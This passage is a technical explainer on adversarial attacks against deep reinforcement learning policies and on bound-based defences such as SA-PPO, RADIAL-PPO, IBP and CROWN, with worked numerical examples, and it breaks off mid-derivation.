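# Certified and bound-based robust training for reinforcement learning policies: SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO and the limits of their guarantees

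## Background: how changed observations mislead a trained policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Training produces a policy, a function that takes an observation of the surroundings and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and someone who knows a neural network can often change its output a great deal by changing its input very slightly. A network that labels photographs then gives a wrong label, while one that steers a machine takes a wrong action, and then perhaps another at the next step, from a worse position.

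SA-PPO (2020) and RADIAL-PPO (2021) modify an older training algorithm, PPO, to reduce this weakness in the policy itself. They calculate how far the policy's action can move when its input changes within a fixed range, and they penalise that movement or its consequences. Both methods require a precise definition of what an attacker may do.

### A walking robot as a decision process

Walker2d is a simulated two-legged robot and a standard test for control algorithms. At each time step the policy receives 17 numbers and returns six, each between −1 and 1, according to Gym's *Walker2D* page. The outputs are torques at the joints. The inputs include the height and tilt of the torso and, according to lamour-rl's *walker2d env*, the angles of the thigh, leg and foot on each side. The rest are velocities. The robot earns reward for moving forward and loses a little for effort. In the current version,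 documented by Gymnasium, an episode lasts 1000 steps unless the robot falls, and a torso tilt of more than one radian counts as a fall.

Formally this is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, transition probabilities p(s′|s, a) for landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone. The return is the discounted sum of rewards,

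G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

so that with γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return when the policy acts from there on. The action-value Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards.

PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, searches for a policy with a high return. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe a loop: run the current policy for a while, record what happens, improve the policy with several passes over the record, then start again with a fresh one. The difficulty lies in the several passes. The record comes from the old policy, and an optimiser that leans on it too hard will drive the new policy towards behaviour for which the record holds no evidence. PPO therefore maximises a deliberately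 cautious objective:

L(θ) = E[ min( ρₜ(θ) Âₜ , clip(ρₜ(θ), 1 − c, 1 + c) Âₜ ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights of the network. The probability ratio ρₜ(θ) = π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ) compares how likely the recorded action is under the new policy and under the old one; it starts at 1. The advantage Âₜ estimates how much better that action turned out than the policy's average from the same state. In its one-step form it is rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), with a second network supplying the values. A positive advantage is a reason to make the action more likely. The clip holds the ratio between 1 − c and 1 + c. (The usual symbols are r for the ratio and ε for the clipping width, but r is also the reward and ε is also the attacker's budget.)

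Taking the minimum of the plain and clipped products removes the gain from moving the ratio too far while keeping the penalty for a mistake. With c = 0.2, an advantage of 2 and a ratio of 1.5, the plain product is 3 and the clipped one is 2.4. The objective takes 2.4, so raising the ratio further gains nothing. If the advantage is −2 at the same ratio, the products are −3 and −2.4. The objective takes −3, so the full gradient still pushes the ratio back down. On seven simulated robot tasks, including Walker2d, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with c = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the formula in the same form, as the baseline it departs from.

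For a robot, the network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution for each torque, and the action is sampled from these distributions. PPO's clip limits how far an update can usefully move the distributions at a given observation, but attackers can exploit the fact that it doesn't limit how much they differ between neighbouring observations under the same policy.

### A false reading, a true state

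Suppose an attacker tampers with the walker's sensors so that the policy receives a right knee angle of 0.33 radians when the true angle is 0.30. The policy computes torques for a knee at 0.33, but the simulator applies them to the knee at 0.30, and the next state depends on the true angle and those torques. The attacker can harm the robot only through the policy's action, because the tampering doesn't directly change the robot's physical state.

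*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced SA-PPO, formalizes this situation as a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). An SA-MDP is an MDP with an adversary ν that replaces each state s with an observation ν(s). The policy draws its action from π(·|ν(s)), while rewards and transitions still depend on s. The adversary must choose ν(s) from a perturbation set B(s), which contains every observation that may stand in for s. Without this restriction there would be little to study, because the policy could do no better than ignore its input.

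The usual choice of B(s) is an l-infinity ball with budget ε:

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε at once, so the allowed observations form a box, which has 131,072 corners for the walker's 17 coordinates. Zhang and colleagues set ε = 0.05 for Walker2d after bringing all the coordinates to a common scale, so ε is not in radians. A policy that withstands every observation in the box also withstands sensor errors of up to the same size, whether or not anyone is attacking it. But the worst case is far worse than random noise. In their tests, an ordinary PPO walker received a reward of about 4,620 per episode undisturbed, 4,480 under random noise within the box, and 914 under the strongest of five attacks with the same limit.

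Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary is a fixed function of the current state. For a fixed policy, a strongest adversary of this kind exists, and a version of the standard value computation converges to the policy's return under that adversary. An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best in every state, but an SA-MDP may not. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example in which raising the return from one state lowers it from another. In the same example, the policy that is optimal without an attacker earns nothing once the attacker swaps the observations, while a policy that acts at random earns the same return as before because its actions don't depend on the observations.

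Since the harm passes through the action, one needs a measure of how much the action distribution has changed. The total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions P and Q:

D_TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap, and it equals the largest disagreement between them about the probability of any event. For a continuous action such as a torque an integral replaces the sum, and the integral is often awkward to compute. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is easier:

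D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) )

The KL divergence D_KL(P‖Q) is 0 when P and Q are the same, has no upper limit, and generally changes when P and Q are swapped. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance satisfies D_TV ≤ √(½ D_KL). If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the true observation (P) and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the false one (Q), the total variation distance is 0.2 and the KL divergence is about 0.085. Pinsker's bound is then about 0.206, slightly above the actual distance.

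For the walker, if the spread of the Gaussian does not depend on the observation, the KL divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts in the six means, each measured in standard deviations. If only one mean torque shifts by one standard deviation, the KL divergence and the Pinsker bound are both 0.5, while the true total variation distance is 0.38. If all six shift by that much, the true distance is about 0.78, but the bound is 1.22, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees that the policy behaves almost as before, but a large one neither guarantees this nor rules it out.

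### What else an adversary may change

An attacker can change the policy's actions instead of its observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a car whose policy chooses a steering angle α while the wheels turn by α plus an error. An attacker can also alter the dynamics, for example by making a robot's torso heavier or the floor slippery. The policy's observations are then accurate, but the environment no longer responds as it did in training. Another agent in the environment, such as an opponent in a game, can interfere too, but only through its own legal moves.

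SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO address only changed observations. This limit matters most when the policy faces an opponent. An opponent who walks across the room also changes what the policy observes, but the opponent has actually moved, the change is usually far larger than ε, and the right response may well be a different action. A policy that holds its action steady within a small box around the observation has no particular protection against such a move.

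Convention partly explains why so much work focuses on the box. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), which introduced RADIAL, explains that it studies norm-bounded changes to observations because many earlier papers had adopted the same threat. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares attacks on observations, actions and dynamics, and considers the attack on dynamics the more realistic risk. The box's one real merit is that it is simple enough to calculate with.

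### The first attacks

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, altered the screen images fed to trained policies for four Atari video games. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from image classification, which computes whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the network's loss, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Games don't supply a correct action for computing the loss, so they treated the policy's preferred action as correct. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. Attacks computed on one policy also worked, though less well, on another policy trained separately for the same game.

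That ε is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so rounding to 8 bits removes the perturbation. An attacker would have to alter the input after image processing but before it reaches the network. The result is evidence of how sensitive a trained policy is to small input changes, but weaker evidence of what someone could do by altering physical objects.

In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) found that FGSM was at least ten times as effective as random noise in Pong. They also timed their attack, which is not possible against a classifier that labels a single image. They altered frames only when the policy's value estimate was high, which in Pong means a point is near. Altering about 120 frames per episode this way did far more damage than altering 125 at regular intervals.

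FGSM takes a single step, and the standard attack today repeats it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α sign ∇L(xₖ) )

The attacker starts at a point in the box, often a random one, and computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input. It then takes a small step of size α in the direction that raises the loss and applies Π, which moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge. The loss usually stops rising after some tens of repetitions. Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better.

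This claim remains a conjecture about image classifiers. When PGD finds a bad input, it proves that the worst case is at least that bad. If PGD finds none, a bad input may still exist, so the certified methods compute output bounds, which are limits that the network's output provably stays within over the whole box.

An attacker targeting a policy must also choose L. Huang and colleagues pushed the policy away from its best action. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, objected that this need not make the worst action more likely, and instead pushed the policy towards the action with the lowest Q-value. Zhang and colleagues later found that the gradient for this attack was computed incorrectly, using the action's value at the false state. The action should be evaluated at the true state, because the robot is still there. The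 corrected attack was more successful.

### Retraining on attacked observations

The obvious defence against attacks that can be computed is to train on them, as Mądry and colleagues had done for images. Their method, adversarial training, adjusts a network's weights to minimise the loss on the worst perturbation of each training image. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified 89 per cent of handwritten digits and 46 per cent of small colour photographs.

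Early attempts to apply this to policies gave mixed results. Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent on perturbed frames and found it more resilient, even to perturbations of other sizes, but called the finding preliminary. When they mapped the agent's chosen action across the inputs around a single frame, the action changed often between nearby inputs before retraining and, if anything, more often afterwards.

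In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked deep Q-networks while they were training on Breakout and Pong. These networks estimate a Q-value for each action and pick the action with the highest. When the attacker altered 20 or 40 per cent of observations, the agents' scores fell and then recovered. At 80 or 100 per cent, they did not recover within the experiment. The agents that recovered did better under later attacks than agents that had not been attacked during training. On Pong, however, the improvement reported by Zhang and colleagues was only from −21, the lowest possible score, to −5, where a perfect game scores +21.

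Pattanaik and colleagues reported large improvements from adversarial training, but they tested their agents under changed dynamics (masses, lengths and friction), so their results do not show how the agents would have performed with altered observations.

Copying adversarial training from image classification causes trouble because a policy generates its own training data, whereas a classifier trains on the same fixed images however badly it does under attack. A half-trained walker that is attacked at every step falls almost at once. Its updates then come mostly from falls, and it stops collecting the long stretches of steady walking from which it could learn. Behzadan and Munir's threshold is consistent with this account, although they attribute it to the agent's memory, which must hold enough perturbed experience before random samples from it reflect the attack.

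A photograph also has a correct label, which still applies after its pixels are slightly altered, but the walker has no correct torque to train on. If the policy's own preferred action is used as the label, then early in training the defence often reinforces a wrong action. If training relies on the reward instead, it pairs a false observation with the consequences of the true state. Two true states that require opposite torques may both be within reach of the same false observation, so the network can receive contradictory training signals for the same input.

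*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) states that these defences provide some robustness but do not guarantee better performance under attack. When Zhang and colleagues trained PPO walkers this way for comparison, the robots could barely move even without an attack.

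## How output bounds on an action are computed

Take a policy network small enough to check by hand. It receives two numbers, s₁ and s₂, passes them through two hidden units and returns a mean action μ:

h₁ = relu(s₁ − s₂)

h₂ = relu(s₁ + s₂)

μ = 2h₁ − h₂

The function relu(z) returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so a hidden unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. At the true observation (0.5, 0.2), both units are on, with h₁ = 0.3 and h₂ = 0.7, and the mean action μ is −0.1. An attacker with budget ε may move s₁ and s₂ by up to ε each. Output bounds are two numbers that μ must stay between under any such change.

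Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the method that needs the least computation to bound the output. It replaces every input and computed value in the network with an interval. With ε = 0.1, s₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and s₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, so s₁ − s₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and s₁ + s₂ between 0.5 and 0.9. Both intervals are positive, so relu leaves them unchanged, and they become the bounds on h₁ and h₂. Since μ = 2h₁ − h₂, its lower bound uses the smallest h₁ and the largest h₂, 2 × 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.7. Its upper bound uses the largest h₁ and the smallest h₂, 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

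No observation in the box produces either extreme. For h₁ to be 0.1, s₁ must be 0.4, but for h₂ to be 0.9, s₁ must be 0.6. IBP computes the two intervals separately, and the fact that both units share the same inputs drops out of the calculation. Since both units stay on throughout this box, the policy there is simply

μ = 2(s₁ − s₂) − (s₁ + s₂) = s₁ − 3s₂

and the true range is −0.5 to 0.3. The input s₁ reaches the output with weight 2 through one unit and −1 through the other. The net weight is 1, but IBP adds the sizes and gets 3. Its interval is half as wide again as it needs to be. It is still valid, because it contains every mean action the policy can produce. It proves that the attacker can't shift the mean action by more than 0.6, when the real limit is 0.4.

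### A hidden unit that may switch off

With ε = 0.2, s₁ − s₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.7, so h₁ may be on or off and lies between 0 and 0.7. The other unit stays on and lies between 0.3 and 1.1. IBP now gives μ a lower bound of 2 × 0 − 1.1 = −1.1 and an upper bound of 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1.

A tighter method, CROWN, keeps s₁ and s₂ as symbols until the last step so that their contributions can cancel. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced it two years before the paper's first author, Huan Zhang, led the work on SA-PPO. The bend in relu makes this difficult, so CROWN bounds relu between two straight lines, a step called linear relaxation.

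Write z for the input s₁ − s₂. The relu curve passes through (−0.1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7) at the ends of the interval. Because the curve bends upwards, the straight line joining those points never falls below it in between. The slope is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, so

relu(z) ≤ 0.875(z + 0.1)

The lower line can be any az with a slope a between 0 and 1, since all of these stay at or below relu(z). CROWN sets a = 1 when the interval extends at least as far above zero as below it, and a = 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the line and the curve. Here a = 1, so the lower line is z.

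An upper bound on μ uses the upper line for h₁, since h₁ enters with a positive weight:

μ ≤ 2 × 0.875(s₁ − s₂ + 0.1) − (s₁ + s₂) = 0.75s₁ − 2.75s₂ + 0.175

Over the box, this upper bound is largest at s₁ = 0.7, s₂ = 0, where it equals 0.7. The lower line gives μ ≥ s₁ − 3s₂, which is smallest at s₁ = 0.3, s₂ = 0.4, where it equals −0.9. CROWN's interval is therefore [−0.9, 0.7], compared with [−1.1, 1.1] from IBP.

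The true range is [−0.8, 0.7]. The policy's lowest mean action occurs at (0.4, 0.4), where h₁ switches off. CROWN's lower bound is 0.1 too low because it uses the line z as the lower bound on h₁, and z becomes negative below that point while h₁ stays at 0. A lower line of slope ½ would have given μ ≥ −2s₂ ≥ −0.8, which is exact. Fast-Lin, an older method that gives both lines the same slope, also does slightly better here, at −0.875. CROWN's rule minimises the area between the lines at each unit separately, without accounting for the later layers.

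The rule improved the bounds on larger networks. Using 100 test images per network, Zhang, Weng and colleagues measured the largest ε at which each method could prove that no perturbation would change the label to a randomly chosen wrong one. On average, CROWN's ε was 21 per cent larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer network for handwritten digits, and 26 per cent larger on a seven-layer network for small colour photographs.

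### The rules for larger networks

For IBP it is convenient to describe each interval by its centre c and radius r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

c′ = Wc + b,  r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Most activation functions, including relu and tanh, never decrease, so IBP simply applies them to the two ends of the interval. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put the cost at about two ordinary passes through the network. On a small digit classifier, one pass over the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with adversarial training that used seven PGD steps. An earlier training method based on convex relaxation took two minutes.

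They also avoid some of the looseness at the output by merging the last linear layer with the comparison between actions before computing any bound. Suppose a policy scores its two discrete actions h₁ + h₂ and h₂, using the hidden units above with ε = 0.1. Bounding the scores separately gives [0.6, 1.4] and [0.5, 0.9], which overlap and so don't prove which action scores higher. But the difference between the scores is h₁, which is at least 0.1, so the policy always prefers the first action. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, merging the last layer this way brought a small but consistent improvement.

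CROWN works backwards from the output. For an upper bound, it replaces each hidden unit that has a positive coefficient by its upper line and each unit with a negative coefficient by its lower line. It then multiplies through by the weights of that layer, which gives new coefficients on the layer before, and repeats until only the inputs remain. What is left is a linear function λ·s + k, and its maximum over the box has a closed form:

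max = λ·s₀ + ε Σ|λᵢ| + k

where s₀ is the true observation. In the worked network λ = (0.75, −2.75) and k = 0.175, so the maximum is −0.175 + 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.175 = 0.7, as before. A lower bound swaps the two lines and subtracts the ε term. The same procedure covers tanh and other smooth activations, given a suitable pair of lines for each.

CROWN takes a lot of computation because it needs an interval for each unit's input before it can draw that unit's lines, and it gets each interval by another backward pass. For m layers of n units, the total work grows as m²n³. In 2018, on a single processor core, CROWN took about 17 seconds per image for a network with seven layers of 1,024 units, and about a minute for one with over 10,000 units. Exact answers take far longer to compute. Finding the smallest harmful perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-complete, and the exact solver Reluplex could take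 several hours on a network with 300 units.

Training needs a compromise, because the bounds must be recomputed whenever the weights change. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which uses IBP for the intervals inside the network and makes a backward CROWN pass only for the final output. On the worked network this gives the same bounds as CROWN, since the inputs to the first hidden layer have exact intervals either way. The two methods can differ only in deeper networks. CROWN-IBP can also take a weighted average of its bound and the IBP bound. With equal weights and ε = 0.2, the interval would be [−1.0, 0.9], which is valid because the two intervals being averaged are valid.

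The auto_LiRPA library derives such bounds automatically, which avoids the tedium of deriving them separately for every network design. Given a computation and a set of allowed inputs, it returns a bound that is a differentiable function of the weights, so an optimiser can lower the bound like any other loss. Zhang and colleagues used the library for SA-PPO, with the IBP-plus-backward scheme, and reported that it could run with about three times the computation of an ordinary forward pass.

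Computing these bounds is practical for a robot policy because the network is small. The SA-PPO walker's policy has two hidden layers of 64 units, far fewer than a typical image classifier. However, the bounds are computed many times. Each of the 976 training iterations collects 2,048 observations and passes over them ten times, so recomputing the bounds on every pass takes about 20 million bound computations. Even so, simulating the robot takes up much of the training time. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* reports that RADIAL-PPO, which uses plain IBP, took about two-thirds as long to train on the simulated robots as SA-PPO with CROWN-IBP. A full run took about an hour and a half on a desktop processor.

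### Why bounds loosen, and how training tightens them

IBP's bounds can also get looser with depth. If several copies of the worked network's hidden layer, which turns (s₁, s₂) into (s₁ − s₂, s₁ + s₂), are stacked with biases large enough to keep every unit on, IBP doubles the radius at each layer. But two layers together turn (s₁, s₂) into (−2s₂, 2s₁) plus constants, so the true radius doubles only every two layers. After eight layers, IBP gives a radius of 256ε, while the true radius is 16ε. CROWN is exact on this stack because every unit stays on. How quickly IBP loosens in a real network depends on how much the weights cancel one another.

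Both methods give looser bounds as ε grows. When ε doubled in the worked network, the excess width of the IBP interval grew from 0.4 to 0.7, and that of the CROWN interval from 0 to 0.1. CROWN's error arises only at units that could be either on or off. A larger box makes more units uncertain and widens the gap between the two lines at each of them. Errors also compound in a deep network. If the interval for an early layer is too wide, a later unit may appear uncertain when it never switches, and the relaxation then loosens the bound there unnecessarily.

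IBP can still be useful for training because its looseness depends on the weights, which training changes. For example, a network with h₁ = relu(s₁), h₂ = relu(s₂) and μ = h₁ − 3h₂ produces the same mean action as the original at every observation in the ε = 0.1 box. IBP bounds this network's mean action exactly, at [−0.5, 0.3], because each input reaches the output by only one route. If the loss includes the width of the IBP interval, gradient descent can lower the loss by moving towards weights of this kind, even where the policy's behaviour stays the same.

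Gowal and colleagues observed this in a small network trained on 13 points in a plane. The IBP box around its possible outputs was far too large at first but fitted closely by the end of training. They then compared IBP with a much slower exact solver on networks trained with IBP, measuring the share of test images for which each method could not prove the label correct. IBP did almost as well as the solver for digits at ε = 0.3 (8.21 per cent against 8.05), but the gap was wider for colour photographs at ε = 2/255 (55.88 per cent against 49.98).

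At ε = 8/255 on the same photographs, the figures were 68.44 and 67.96 per cent. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* reports, citing Gowal's team, that this result required an extra adversarial-training loss. Without that loss, the figures were 73.52 and 72.91 per cent, because the network itself was worse, though the bounds were about as tight.

Bound-based training needs to start at ε = 0, where the bounds equal the actual output and the loss is the ordinary one, and then increase ε slowly to its target. Gowal and colleagues found this schedule necessary and confirmed it with experiments that omitted it. A plausible reason is that an untrained network's bounds at full ε are so wide that the easiest way to narrow them is to make the output almost independent of the input. For example, a walking robot that applies the same torques regardless of its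 sensor readings has perfectly tight bounds but cannot stay upright.

Both robust versions of PPO follow this advice by increasing ε gradually. SA-PPO raises ε linearly from 0 to its target over the first three-quarters of training, then holds it there. On the simulated robots, RADIAL-PPO trains normally for the first quarter of its steps, then increases ε exponentially at first and linearly after that. The slow start gives the policy time to learn to walk before the bounds have much effect.

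How loose the bounds can be in training also depends on the loss that uses them. Zhang and colleagues avoided plain IBP because earlier work had found it unstable. The RADIAL paper reports that an agent trained with Zhang's Q-network method and plain IBP bounds played perfect Pong but scored 0 on the Atari game BankHeist, both without an attack. RADIAL itself scored about 1,350 on BankHeist with IBP bounds and about 1,340 with the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds, which take more computation. On RoadRunner, it scored roughly 44,500 with IBP and 35,200 with CROWN-IBP. In these few games, RADIAL showed no sign of needing the tighter bounds.

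### What a bound proves and an attack does not

The attacks described earlier can only approach the lowest mean action from above. In the worked network with ε = 0.2, μ rises with s₁ and falls with s₂ at the true observation, so a single FGSM step to minimize μ goes to (0.3, 0.4), where μ = −0.7. This overshoots the point where h₁ switches off. PGD with steps of 0.04 gets closer but ends up alternating between (0.38, 0.40) and (0.42, 0.40), where μ = −0.78. With steps of 0.05, it can land exactly on the minimum at (0.4, 0.4), but the attacker could not tell from the output that this was the minimum.

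| Calculation at ε = 0.2 | Lowest mean action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | −0.70 | found at an actual observation |
| PGD, steps of 0.04 | −0.78 | found at an actual observation |
| True minimum | −0.80 | exact |
| CROWN | −0.90 | proven limit |
| IBP | −1.10 | proven limit |

The true worst case lies between the strongest attack result and the tightest bound, so it is known almost exactly when the two are close. If they are far apart, the attack is weak or the bound is loose, and the two values alone aren't enough to tell which.

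PGD can miss adversarial examples even on small networks. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, a network still classified a handwritten eight correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points. An exhaustive search within the same perturbation budget found a version that the network classified as a two.

The difference also matters during training. A method that penalises the worst perturbation found by gradient search lowers an underestimate of the true worst case, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the gap can be large. Lowering a proven upper bound guarantees a limit on the worst case, but it may also penalise movement that no attacker could cause, as IBP would in the worked network.

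Training a network to have a provable error limit can worsen its ordinary performance. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on reduced images from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, with ε = 1/255. Adversarial training gave error rates of 52 per cent on clean images and 70 per cent under PGD, but no proven limit. IBP training gave error rates of 84 per cent on clean images and 91 per cent under PGD, with a proven limit of 94 per cent. A user who trusts PGD to find the worst case would strongly prefer the adversarially trained network. The IBP-trained network had 1.8 million hidden units, against 128 in the SA-PPO walker's policy, so the same calculation is much easier for a control policy.

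## SA-PPO: penalising the largest change in the action distribution

SA-PPO adds one term to PPO's objective, which penalises the largest shift an attacker could cause in the action distribution at each observation in the training data. Keeping the actions steady matters to a user only as a means to a good return. Zhang and colleagues relate the shift in the action distribution to the loss of return through the theory of the SA-MDP, which begins with the value of a fixed policy under an optimal attacker.

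### The value of a policy under its worst attacker

For a fixed policy π, let Ṽ(s) be the expected return from state s when the adversary makes the most damaging choice at every step. Theorem 2 of the 2020 paper gives an equation for it:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′) ]

The minimum represents the attacker's choice of observation. Removing it and replacing ŝ with s gives the ordinary equation for the value of a policy.

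To solve the equation, one starts with Ṽ = 0 everywhere, computes the right-hand side for every state by trying each allowed observation, replaces the old values with the results, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 sweeps reduce it a hundredfold. The procedure works because the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, in which its actions are the observations it may show and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. A finite MDP always has a deterministic strategy that is best in every state, so the attacker gains nothing by randomising. Because the attacker's problem is an MDP, reinforcement learning can also be used to train an attacker.

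### A problem with no best policy

Choosing the policy is harder, as the three-state example in the same paper shows. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next state, with state 3 leading back to state 1. The reward is 1 for moving from state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

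Without an attacker, the best policy moves out of state 1 and stays in any other state. It earns 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any starting state. The attacker shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3. The agent then takes the wrong action every time and earns 0. A policy that flips a coin at every step earns 0.5 per step on average, for an expected return of 50, and false observations cannot change that.

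| Policy | Value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 43 | 85 | 71 |

*Values under the worst attacker, γ = 0.99*

Of the eight deterministic policies, six stay for some observations and move for others, so the attacker can always trigger the wrong action and hold their value to 0. The other two ignore the observation, and each does worse than the coin flip in at least one of the three states. This proves Theorem 3, that under attack there can be a randomised policy that no deterministic policy matches in every state, which never happens in an ordinary MDP.

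Staying with probability 0.9, whatever the observation, beats the coin flip from every state. Raising the probability to 0.99 helps an agent that starts in state 2 but hurts one that starts in state 1. To earn the full 100 from state 2, the policy must stay with certainty whatever it observes, because the attacker can show any of the three observations there. But an agent that starts in state 1 then stays there forever and earns nothing. So no stationary policy, meaning one that depends only on the current observation, is best in every state (Theorem 4).

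Zhang and colleagues suggested that a policy with memory might escape this result. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) used the same example to prove that it doesn't. The attacker can show the agent the same sequence of observations from state 1 as from state 2, so remembering them doesn't help the agent tell the states apart. But Kaplowitz and colleagues also prove that a policy with the highest worst-case return exists if the probabilities of the starting states are known. They compute such policies approximately, and their largest tests look twelve steps ahead in the Atari game Freeway. A Walker2d episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a continuum of states, so SA-PPO has the more modest aim of limiting how much an attacker can reduce the return of a policy that PPO is already improving.

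### From action distance to lost return

Theorem 5 supplies the limit. If V(s) is the policy's value without an attacker, then

max over s of [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α · max over s and over ŝ in B(s) of D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] max |R|

The loss of value is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance that any allowed perturbation can cause in any state. If the policy ignores its input, as with the coin flip, both the distance and the loss are 0.

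In the proof, a fixed attacker shows the agent ν(s) in state s, so the agent behaves exactly like an unattacked agent with the policy π′(·|s) = π(·|ν(s)). The remaining step is to bound how much the returns of π and π′ can differ when their action distributions are close in every state. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) had already given such a bound for a training method that keeps a robot within safety limits while it learns. The bound adds two kinds of loss. In each state, π′ chooses different actions and so collects different rewards, a difference of at most 2 max |R| times the distance between the two action distributions. The different actions also lead to different states, and this effect accumulates over the episode, which is why (1 − γ)² appears in the denominator.

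Zhang and colleagues' proof uses a version of the bound that lacks a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which Achiam and colleagues include in the immediate-reward term. Restoring the factor simplifies α to 2 max |R|/(1 − γ)². The correction is slight when γ is close to 1.

The size of α is a more serious problem. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the discount factor used for the walker. Then γ/(1 − γ)² = 9,900 and α = 19,802, or 20,000 with the correction. No policy can have a value above 100, so no attacker can reduce it by more than 100. The theorem is therefore informative only if the distance is below 100/19,802, or about 0.005. This would require that the attacker could not change the probability of any event by more than about half a percentage point at any state.

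Part of the trouble is a loose proof. Let δ be the largest distance, and imagine the attacked and unattacked agents side by side with the same luck. One can pair their random draws so that they choose different actions with probability at most δ at each step. They have made the same choices up to and including step t with probability at least (1 − δ)^(t+1), counting steps from 0, and once they part the attacked agent loses at most 1 per step. The total loss is then at most

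1/(1 − γ) − (1 − δ)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

At δ = 0.005 this comes to 33, where Theorem 5 gives 99. At δ = 0.2 it comes to 96 out of 100.

The rest of the problem affects any argument that uses only the total variation distance. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while it is upright, always takes the right action when not attacked, and falls for good after a single wrong one. If an attacker can cause the wrong action with probability δ at each step, the loss equals the formula exactly, so no such argument can prove a tighter bound. Theorem 5 still gives a good reason to keep the distance small, because a smaller distance lowers the upper bound on the loss, but it certifies no useful return at the distances that trained policies achieve.

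### The penalty

SA-PPO penalises the KL divergence, which limits the total variation distance through Pinsker's inequality. For two Gaussian distributions over n torques, with means μ and μ̂ and covariance matrices Σ and Σ̂, the divergence is

D_KL = ½ [ log( |Σ̂|/|Σ| ) + tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ) + (μ̂ − μ)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (μ̂ − μ) − n ]

In SA-PPO the covariance doesn't depend on the observation, so Σ̂ = Σ. The logarithm is then 0 and the trace is n, which cancels the −n. If the torques also vary independently, with standard deviations σᵢ, what remains is

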